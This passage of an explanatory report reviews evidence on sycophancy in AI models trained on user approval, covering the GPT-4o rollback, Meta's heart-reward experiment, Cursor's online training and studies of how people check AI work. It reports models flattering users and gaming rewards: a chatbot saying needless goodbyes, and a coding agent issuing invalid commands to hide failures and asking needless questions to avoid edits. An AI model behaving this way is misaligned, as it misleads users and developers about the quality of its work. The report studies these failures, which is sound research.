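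Time and tools also affect how well people judge answers. Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes per question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people couldn't finish in that time. Even before the training, they misjudged over 40% of the answers, compared with about 50% for guessing. The students had ten minutes and could run the programs, and they misjudged 31%. But tools help only if people use them to test the right thing. Once the model had learned to pass simple tests, the students were wrong nearly half the time.

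The effect of stronger optimisation depends on which responses the reward model scores highly. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, the difference in undeserved agreement grew from 0.3 points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000, and showed no sign of levelling off. A developer who stopped training early would have barely noticed the problem.

Stronger optimisation can also improve honesty. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, choosing from more answers made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give kinder feedback on work that users said they liked. The same reward model can therefore make one kind of sycophancy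 rarer in one setting and more common in another. The two procedures started from different models and used different prompts, so the results don't show which method is safer.

In another test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, generated 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the picked answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge that always preferred the truth did the picking. For many misconceptions, then, the model had produced a truthful answer that the reward model did not pick.

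The last difference is whether any part of the reward depends on correctness. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward for correctness alone, given to the reading model only for choosing the right answer and to the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness improved in both tasks, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose far less than it had after the approval-based training. Chandna and colleagues' criticism of the code may apply here too, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their direction agrees with the experiments on mathematics and code described earlier.

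Despite the improvement in accuracy, approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. The reading model had learned to pick better answers but not to argue for them, so readers often said they were unsure. A developer who compared the models by approval alone would have chosen the more persuasive model over the more accurate one.

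## What happened when deployed assistants were trained on user reactions?

Training on user reactions made ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot more pleasing, but neither company reported that it made them more accurate. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the new version flattered people and urged them to act on impulse. Meta's chatbot received up to 28% more heart reactions, but its helpfulness score fell and it began saying goodbye for no reason. Coding tools seem to have had better results, possibly because people tend to remove code that doesn't work.

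Unlike most laboratory experiments on approval, these cases involve real users with their own reasons for asking. The evidence is weaker because the companies decide what to publish. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT update, for example, doesn't give the weight of the thumbs-up reward or compare how often the old and new versions were wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. By Sunday the company had realised that something was wrong, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

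OpenAI usually builds an update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before its release, the GPT-4o update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests required for a release measured it. OpenAI chose to trust its users' reactions over its testers' impressions,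 a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it relied partly on the same signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's A/B tests also measure side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product. If training teaches a model to earn thumbs-up clicks through flattery, the flattery will also improve its results on a test that counts those clicks.

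A short test may also miss problems that build up gradually. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone might enjoy the first compliment but be tired of them by the tenth. A full release to ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users also exposed the model to many more situations than a small test could.

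### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI hasn't shown which change in the update caused the flattery. In what it called an "early assessment", it said that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believes the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, because feedback can favour agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

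Changes that pass separate tests can still lead training to favour flattery when combined. Suppose training scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.4. The flattering answer is still 0.6 points behind with any one change and 0.2 behind with any two, but with all three it is 0.2 ahead, so training starts to favour it.

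OpenAI could have tested how much the thumbs-up reward mattered by training the same update without it. Fully separating the effects of three changes would take eight versions, one for each combination. OpenAI describes no such comparison, so the case is good evidence that a model trained partly on thumbs-up clicks can become sycophantic and still do well in an A/B test, but weaker evidence that the clicks were the main cause.

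Outside accounts tend to emphasise approval. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for example, presents the update as a case of a model pursuing human approval. That reasonably describes what a thumbs-up reward might encourage, but it doesn't explain what part memory or fresher data played.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an extra trial stage in which volunteers could give direct feedback.

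OpenAI also planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it would do less to improve accuracy when users never discover the errors. If nobody questions the growth figure in the heat-pump report, the manager could still be satisfied with the report a year later.

### Meta's training on hearts

Meta's experiment shows cause and effect more clearly, because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model that differed only in the weight of one reward. They first built a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's messages would receive a heart. They trained it on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation. Users rarely give hearts, so the researchers added examples with hearts until these made up 10% of the data.

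The reward model predicted hearts well. It scored a message that had received a heart above one that hadn't about 85% of the time. The researchers also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot that they hadn't trained on hearts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often real users gave hearts when they tried those versions.

But the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Han and colleagues had noticed that users gave some hearts to factual answers that seemed correct, yet the model mainly learned to recognise warm, empathetic language and farewells. They concluded that the model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

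They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta. In all three, the helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3. The heart reward had a weight of 0 in one version, 0.1 in another and 0.3 in the third. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No heart reward | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
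| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means going from about 1,000 to about 1,280 per million messages. The 95% confidence interval for this increase is roughly 19% to 37%. For the smaller weight, it is just under 1% to 19%, so the true gain there could be very small. Both intervals should be somewhat wider, because they treat every message as independent when one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

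The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Answers stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship, where a warm tone may be much of what people want. A user who gives more hearts to a more cheerful role-playing partner isn't misjudging its quality. The risk is in factual questions, which the same model also answers, because rewarding cheerfulness doesn't train it to answer them correctly.

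### Why the chatbot said goodbye

Messages containing "bye" received twice the usual share of hearts because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. They were probably reacting to the conversation, but the reward model learned to give high scores to the farewell itself.

Training then used those scores. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, the reward model picked the best, and training made answers like it more likely. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. With the larger heart weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye on every turn, most often when the user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

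The helpfulness reward should have discouraged needless farewells, but Han and colleagues applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so nothing directly penalised these farewells on the prompts used for the heart reward. They suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores highly for helpfulness, but left this for future work.

The farewells can explain only a small part of the increase in hearts. With the larger weight, the share of messages containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. Even if each extra farewell had doubled that message's chance of getting a heart, total hearts would have risen by about 2%, far less than the actual 28%. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, probably the warmer tone. The goodbyes are still a good illustration of reward hacking because they were easy to notice and count.

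### What hearts and helpfulness scores measure

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because hearts predicted whether new users would still be active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They compared the share of messages people reacted to on that first day with the odds that they came back.

| Ten-point increase in | Change in the odds of returning |
|---|---|
| Messages given a heart | +8% |
| Thumbs-up share | +5% |
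| Thumbs-down share | −7% |

For someone with an even chance of returning, 8% higher odds means a chance of about 52% instead of 50%. The simplest explanation is that people who enjoy the chatbot both leave hearts and come back. The researchers adjusted for factors such as how many prompts people wrote on the first day, but such adjustments can't fully account for how much someone likes the product or wants company.

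This correlation therefore doesn't show that training a model to earn more hearts will bring people back. Even if hearts did cause people to return, at 8% for every ten percentage points, the 0.028-point rise in the heart rate would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues don't give retention figures for the three versions, but they warn that earning hearts with farewells could reduce long-term engagement, since a chatbot that keeps ending the conversation gives people less reason to continue.

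The fall in the helpfulness score is also hard to interpret. Han and colleagues describe it as a drop of 4% with the smaller heart weight and 16% with the larger one. These percentages mean little, because adding the same number to every score would change them without changing any of the reward model's predictions. Under the usual formula for turning scores into preferences, the larger weight's drop of 0.25 points predicts that raters would choose the answer from the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time. For the smaller weight, the figure is about 52%. By this measure, the larger weight made answers noticeably less helpful on average, though far from useless.

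The score also measures accuracy only indirectly. The helpfulness reward model learned from trained annotators' choices between answers in general conversation, reasoning and following instructions. An answer can lose points for being wrong, being incomplete or ignoring part of the request. A chatbot that replied to a question with a friendly goodbye would score badly without saying anything false. The 16% drop might include more factual errors, but the published results aren't enough to tell how many.

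### Coding tools that learn from what users accept

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, trains some of its models on users' reactions within hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how this works for the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

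0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. This is the same rule that makes "I don't know" worthwhile on a test that penalises wrong answers. The difference is that p is the chance that the user accepts the suggestion, which can be high even if the code is wrong. If Cursor's users accepted wrong suggestions as often as the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' experiment missed wrong answers (39%), a suggestion that was certain to be wrong would still earn 0.14 on average. The real rate is probably lower, because these suggestions are short and the programmer often knows what they were about to type.

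The resulting model made fewer suggestions, and users accepted a higher share of them. GitHub reported a similar pattern in 2025 for two of three updates to a competing feature. The last column below estimates the change in total accepted suggestions by multiplying the first two changes.

| Update | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
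| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

Cursor's users thus accepted about as many suggestions as before but had fewer bad ones to dismiss, which helps people who are trying to concentrate. However, the acceptance rate would also rise if a model made only obvious suggestions, so a higher rate alone doesn't show that the model has become better at writing code.

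GitHub instead used user reactions to choose between trained versions of its model. The training reward came from a large AI model that judged each suggestion against written criteria, including whether the edit was correct and easy to read. GitHub then compared promising versions in A/B tests by how often people accepted or hid the suggestions. Although approval isn't part of the reward, GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month, and choosing between them by acceptance rate can still favour whatever pleases users.

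Cursor also trains Composer, an AI agent that carries out larger programming tasks, on what users do after it responds. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can collect reactions, update the model, test it and release a new version about every five hours. In an A/B test, edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often.

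Whether an edit stays in the code is probably a better guide to correctness than a heart reaction. Cursor usually records the result within an hour, and by then the programmer may have run the program and seen it fail. But code can also stay because nobody checked it, and accepting a whole file unread sends the same signal as accepting it after testing every line.

Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had originally excluded cases from the training data if the model issued an invalid command to read a file or run a program. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

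Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward penalised bad edits but not the failure to make one. A question can be the right response to an ambiguous request, but this reward also made it the safest response to a hard one. The model would have made fewer and fewer edits if Cursor hadn't noticed the decline and changed the reward. Standard tests have the opposite problem of encouraging guessing.

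Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because they notice when a model isn't getting their work done. That is plausible for broken commands and needless questions, which interrupt people immediately. But a security flaw that causes no trouble for months would not show up in reactions collected within an hour. The researchers expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

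Cursor also bases part of its model's reward on whether code works, a source of reward that chatbots usually lack. To train Composer 2.5 in 2026, it removed features from working programs, asked the model to rebuild them and checked the results with software tests. However, Cursor reports that training on a large number of these artificial tasks also led to unexpected reward hacking.

### What the live tests could reveal

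All three companies that trained on reactions tested the result on real users, and all three tests were favourable.

| | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction used in training | Thumbs up or down | Hearts | What users did after an edit |
| Main counterweight | Other rewards, including the primary one | Helpfulness and safety rewards | Coding tests before each release |
| Result of the live test | Users seemed to like it | Up to 28% more hearts | More edits kept, fewer complaints |
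| Problem that emerged | Sycophancy | Needless goodbyes | Broken commands, needless questions |

Because an A/B test assigns users at random, it can show that a new model caused a change in their reactions. Meta's result, for example, is strong evidence that the heart reward raised the number of hearts. But each test measured roughly the same reactions that training rewarded, so success mostly showed that the training worked as designed. None of the published live results includes a separate check of whether the answers or edits were right.

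The amount of approval did not reveal the problem in any of these cases, so someone had to look at how the model was earning approval. Meta's researchers read samples of the chatbot's answers, and Cursor monitored how often Composer edited code. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something before the release, but the company recognised the problem only after watching how people used the new version.

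The companies also differed in how strongly other rewards offset user reactions. OpenAI believes its update weakened the reward that had restrained sycophancy. Meta kept its other rewards at fixed weights, and its model stayed closer to normal. This comparison is only suggestive, because thumbs ratings and heart reactions capture different things and the companies didn't measure the same faults. For instance, Meta's helpfulness score wouldn't necessarily fall if the chatbot became more flattering, because annotators may like flattery too.

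### What developers do with reactions now

In training GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations like those on ChatGPT and used the scores as a reward signal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score on a fixed set of difficult messages fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

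The fast model also made fewer factual errors. In typical ChatGPT conversations with web browsing available, the share of its answers with at least one major error was 44% lower than GPT-4o's. An AI grader identified the errors, and people who checked a sample of its judgements agreed with 75% of them. On SimpleQA without web access, accuracy rose only from 44% to 46%, so better use of web search may account for much of the improvement. The two models differ in too many ways to show whether less sycophancy led to fewer errors, but OpenAI evidently didn't have to give up accuracy to reduce it.

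OpenAI still used user reactions to train GPT-5's router, which decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model should answer a request. OpenAI trains the router on when users switch models, which answers they prefer, and measured correctness. Without the correctness measure, the router might learn from users to choose the quicker or friendlier answer when the slower one is more often right.

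User feedback soon affected GPT-5's personality as well. In a notice quoted in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said it was making the model warmer because people had found it too formal. It said it would add small touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests had found no increase in sycophancy. The notice didn't mention accuracy. Warmth training alone raised error rates in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, so a sycophancy test may not rule out a rise in errors. But OpenAI described the change as subtle, and any effect may have been much smaller than in that experiment.

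Anthropic's figures suggest that sycophancy depends heavily on the subject. In a 2026 study of people asking Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, Anthropic used an automatic classifier to judge whether Claude was frank, held its position and gave only deserved praise. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationship support was also among the areas where Meta's heart reward raised approval most. Such questions rarely have answers that can be checked, so a developer who relies on user reactions has little else to correct errors in those reactions.

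Reducing sycophancy can go too far. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and hallucinated less, but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which were too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Users who penalise an assistant for criticising good work are giving useful feedback, because such an assistant is no better calibrated than one that praises bad work.

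OpenAI has also used complaints to test models for factual errors, which doesn't involve rewarding approval. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company collected conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It then had newer models answer the same requests and checked whether they repeated that error or made others. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported error.

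Here OpenAI uses the complaint to find possible errors, and the new answer is checked separately against the facts. Mistakenly reporting a correct answer would therefore do less harm than in training, where the click itself could lower the reward for being right. The comparison between models may still be biased. If some of the conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, the test includes questions chosen because that model had failed them, which would make almost any other model look better.

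The test also covers only errors that somebody noticed and reported. The manager who wrote "This is fantastic" about the heat-pump report would not have flagged its growth figure, so the test would not include that conversation.

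## Does easy approval make people worse at checking the work?

Easy approval may make people worse at checking an assistant's work, but the evidence is indirect. In one experiment, students made almost no progress on a technical task when a chatbot agreed with their mistakes, and most didn't notice it was doing so. In a much larger experiment, people's answers became slightly more accurate after they talked to a chatbot that favoured their initial views. Both experiments varied how much the chatbot agreed with the user, not how much the user praised the chatbot.

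### From a pleasing answer to a missed error

When an answer pleases users, they may approve of it and stop looking for errors, so any remaining errors end up in the finished work. There is good support for the claims that people often approve of wrong answers and that errors nobody looks for usually stay. It is more doubtful that approving of an answer makes people check it less than they otherwise would.

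The damage would depend on how much less people check. Suppose 100 reports contain 10 serious errors, and people catch 70% of the errors in the reports they check. If they check 60 reports, about 6 errors remain. If easy approval leads them to check only 30, about 8 remain. But if the assistant also improves and makes only 5 errors, about 4 remain even when people check only 30 reports, so the finished work can get better while people become more careless.

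A direct test would give people an answer with planted errors, ask a random half of them to praise it, and count how many errors each group then found. None of the studies of AI assistants described so far ran such a test, nor did the two experiments on agreement described next. Bernays and colleagues came closest by assigning some people to praise GPT-4o, but they measured the model's revisions and the participants' later emails, not how carefully anyone checked. The claim that praising an assistant makes people check less is therefore an inference.

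Data from ordinary chats couldn't easily show whether praising an answer makes people check it less. People may check less after praising an answer because they have already checked it, or because little depends on it. Satisfaction might also cause both the praise and the lack of checking. In that case, the manager in the heat-pump example would have left the growth figure unchecked even without typing a thank-you, and discouraging people from thanking assistants wouldn't make them check more.

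### When a chatbot agrees with a mistake

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an assistant approves of the user's mistaken ideas. The researchers gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty programs to repair. One predicted whether people had high incomes, the other predicted the quality of wine, and each contained four planted errors.

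Every student used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and did about equally well on general computer science questions. Before each reply, another model identified any misconceptions in the student's message and passed them to the chatbot. The less sycophantic version tended to correct these misconceptions without special instructions, while the sycophantic version had instructions to support the student's beliefs.

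The students first wrote down what they thought was wrong with the program. They then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve it with the chatbot's help. Bo and colleagues measured progress with the F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms. They calculated

progress = (student's F1 − original F1) / (F1 with all errors fixed − original F1).

A student who fixed nothing would score 0%, and one who fixed everything would score 100%. A student who made the program worse would score below zero.

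| | Sycophantic chatbot | Less sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Average progress | 4.8% | 49.3% |
| Standard deviation | 63.0 | 41.2 |
| Share of time spent over-relying on the chatbot | 47% | 3% |

The difference in progress is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), although results varied widely between students. With the sycophantic chatbot, average progress wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

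Over-reliance here meant acting on a bad idea after the chatbot had confirmed it. One student asked about a problem the program didn't have, got code to fix it, and spent several turns trying to make that code run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

Students acted on the two chatbots' advice about equally often, although the last row of the table might suggest that the sycophantic one made them more trusting. A similar proportion of their questions to each chatbot contained a misconception. The main difference was in the advice they received. When a question contained a misconception, an AI judge found the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate 68% of the time and the sycophantic one more accurate 23% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary trust becomes harmful when an assistant confirms mistakes, but it doesn't show that confirmation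 makes people check less.

The students could check how well the program worked using several measures displayed in their notebooks, but choosing the right measure took some knowledge. The income data contained ten people in the larger group for every one in the smaller group. A program that put everyone in the larger group would be right about 91% of the time but would miss everyone in the smaller group, the people it was supposed to find.

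Bo and colleagues also asked the students how confident they were in 12 statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. Scores ran from −100 for complete confidence in the wrong answer to 100 for complete confidence in the right one. Students scored about 22 points lower with the sycophantic chatbot than with the less sycophantic one, after adjustment for their earlier answers and other factors. Among frequent chatbot users, the estimated gap was about 4 points. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly, so the less sycophantic chatbot mainly made students surer of the right answers and less sure of the wrong ones.

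### Did the students notice?

Twelve of the 24 students said they noticed no difference between the chatbots. Five noticed a difference unrelated to agreement, such as formatting or tone. Only seven described a difference connected to sycophancy, such as one chatbot reinforcing their ideas or offering fewer alternatives.

The students also rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, even though one helped students make ten times as much progress as the other. A company that relied on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more effective chatbot.

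However, the students partly noticed the problem. They thought their programs had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, and said it had given them more alternative ideas. Some blamed themselves for the difference. One student thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions. This could make such a problem hard to detect in user feedback, because people don't complain about an assistant when they blame themselves.

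Correction didn't always help either. One student was convinced that a program couldn't be overfitting, or learning accidental details of its training data, because it used only six features. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly disagreed, but the student ignored its advice and later rated it unreliable.

These results come from a small group at one university, and the experiment probably exaggerates how much real assistants differ. The less sycophantic chatbot was unusually good at correcting people because the model that identified misconceptions had seen the solutions. The two chatbots behaved similarly when someone just asked what was wrong with the code, since an open question gives a sycophantic assistant less to agree with, so the researchers also encouraged students to start with their own theories.

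### When agreement comes with useful information

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found a much less worrying result with about 1,500 people in the United States. The researchers took their 30 tasks from an earlier study so that they could not pick ones likely to produce a particular result. The tasks included estimating a tax bill, dividing money between a savings account and an investment fund, and deciding how much of $3 to send to a stranger.

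Each person did ten tasks. For each task, they first said which way they were leaning, such as towards sending a lot or a little. They made their final choice alone on some tasks, and on others after about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

An AI model counted the considerations that the chatbots raised for and against each person's leaning. Of those the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported the leaning. If people had taken these considerations at face value, those who leaned in opposite directions should have moved further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that people would move apart in this way.

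They moved closer together instead. The table measures the gap between the two groups' final choices in standard deviations, to make different tasks comparable.

| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considerations favouring the person's leaning | – | 62% | 77% |
| Gap between people with opposite leanings | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by about a fifth, while the more sycophantic one left it almost unchanged. The extra sycophancy removed most of this effect but did not make the gap wider than it would have been without a chatbot.

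Choices that move closer together aren't necessarily better, since people can converge on a mistake. But seven of the tasks had a correct answer, and on those the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. This is a small improvement, whereas critics of sycophancy had feared that errors would increase. People also became more confident that they had made the best decision, though not detectably more confident that their initial leaning had been right.

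Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped because it still conveyed information. Although 62% of its considerations favored the user's side, 38% favored the other, and some of those may have been new to the user. People might also expect a chatbot to side with them and discount its agreement accordingly. This would explain why the ordinary chatbot narrowed the differences between people's choices more among frequent AI users, who have had more chances to learn what to expect. It would also explain why the more sycophantic chatbot helped less, since it agreed more than people were used to. Conlon and Schwardmann didn't test this explanation directly.

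The two experiments conflict less than they first appear to. In both, more sycophancy led to worse results. Bo and colleagues had no group that worked without a chatbot, so their experiment can't show whether the sycophantic one was worse than no help. Conlon and Schwardmann had such a group, and on questions with right answers, people did better with the ordinary chatbot than without one. The tasks also differed. A student who spends 15 minutes fixing a problem that doesn't exist loses the time needed to find the real one, whereas someone estimating a tax bill can use the chatbot's number and ignore its praise.

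A third result also suggests that sycophancy doesn't always harm the finished work. Naveed and Fain found no detectable difference in quality between emails people wrote with more and less sycophantic versions of an assistant.

### Feeling faster and being faster

People can also be wrong about whether an assistant helped them. The best-known evidence comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

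Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they thought AI had saved them 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI.

The programmers recorded the times themselves, so their overall impression contradicted their own task-by-task reports. The mistake is understandable because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so no programmer could see directly how much time AI had saved or added. Experts who knew the design of the trial did no better. Economists predicted that AI would reduce the time by 39%, and machine learning researchers predicted 38%.

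The trial is good evidence that satisfied, experienced users can misjudge an assistant's value, but it measured speed, not missed errors. Another programmer typically reviewed the finished code, and the projects had high standards. The programmers may have checked the AI's work very carefully, which could partly explain why they were slow.

The slowdown finding is also out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones.

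| Programmers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. The real savings were probably larger, because the trial missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. Some programmers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but couldn't tell by how much.

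METR's later *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) points to the same conclusion. It compared people using two of Anthropic's models to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot compared two assistants, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

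METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

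People may still misjudge AI's benefits. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because AI makes it quick to produce things that weren't worth making before, such as an interactive dashboard that a research project doesn't need.

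Seven survey respondents said on at least two questions that AI had made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could look at public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. That trial was the only study METR knew of that had measured both real and perceived gains in the same people, so the size of the gap with current assistants is unknown.

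### When the assistant praises the user

Praise from the assistant could weaken checking in a different way, by making users too confident in their own work. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, distinguish it from agreement, since a model can reject someone's argument and still call the person brilliant. They define excess praise as

excess = praise given − praise warranted,

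and count it as zero if the model gave less praise than was warranted. Warranted praise depends on the quality of the user's contribution and on what one would expect from that user. Enthusiasm is reasonable when a five-year-old solves a simple sum, but excessive when an engineer does.

By this measure, 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 contained excessive praise, compared with 15.1% from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude's rate varied widely by subject, from 41.9% for moral reasoning to 1.3% for economics and 0.3% for chemistry. Claude also praised the "poetic, contemplative quality" of a meaningless sentence about the universe. Excessive praise was therefore most common where users would find it hardest to check whether they deserved it.

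These percentages depend on a judgement about how much praise is too much. Two experienced teachers labelled responses independently, and their labels agreed only moderately with the researchers'. The study also tested models with invented users, so it doesn't show how the praise affects people.

Experiments with people suggest that validation can affect trust and behaviour. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people were less willing to repair a past conflict after using a sycophantic AI than after using one designed to be the opposite. This comparison can't show whether the sycophantic AI was worse than no AI. In another study they describe, by Sun and Wang, people trusted an AI more when it agreed with them without flattery, but their attitudes towards self-driving cars, the topic of the study, barely changed. People who trust an AI more could plausibly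 check its work less, but higher stated trust doesn't show that they missed more errors.

### People who check anyway

Flattery sometimes makes people more suspicious. Some students in Bo and colleagues' experiment said they treated a cheerful, agreeable tone in everyday chatbots as a warning that the answer might be wrong, and one said they would "rather have the chatbot be rude".

In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) found more deliberate checks in discussions on Reddit's r/ChatGPT forum from the second half of 2025. Some users asked the same question in different ways to see whether the answer changed. Others compared ChatGPT's answers with those from another model, a search engine or a book. One user, who relied on ChatGPT to help run a startup, proposed weak business ideas on purpose and found that ChatGPT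 supported them all.

These accounts show that users can catch an assistant being too agreeable, but not how many do. The researchers searched for posts about flattery and agreement, so they mostly found people who had already noticed the behavior. Many of the checks also require knowledge of the subject. The startup founder could test ChatGPT with bad ideas only because they knew the ideas were bad, and one student in Bo and colleagues' study said it was easy to spot wrong information in a familiar field but not in the experiment.

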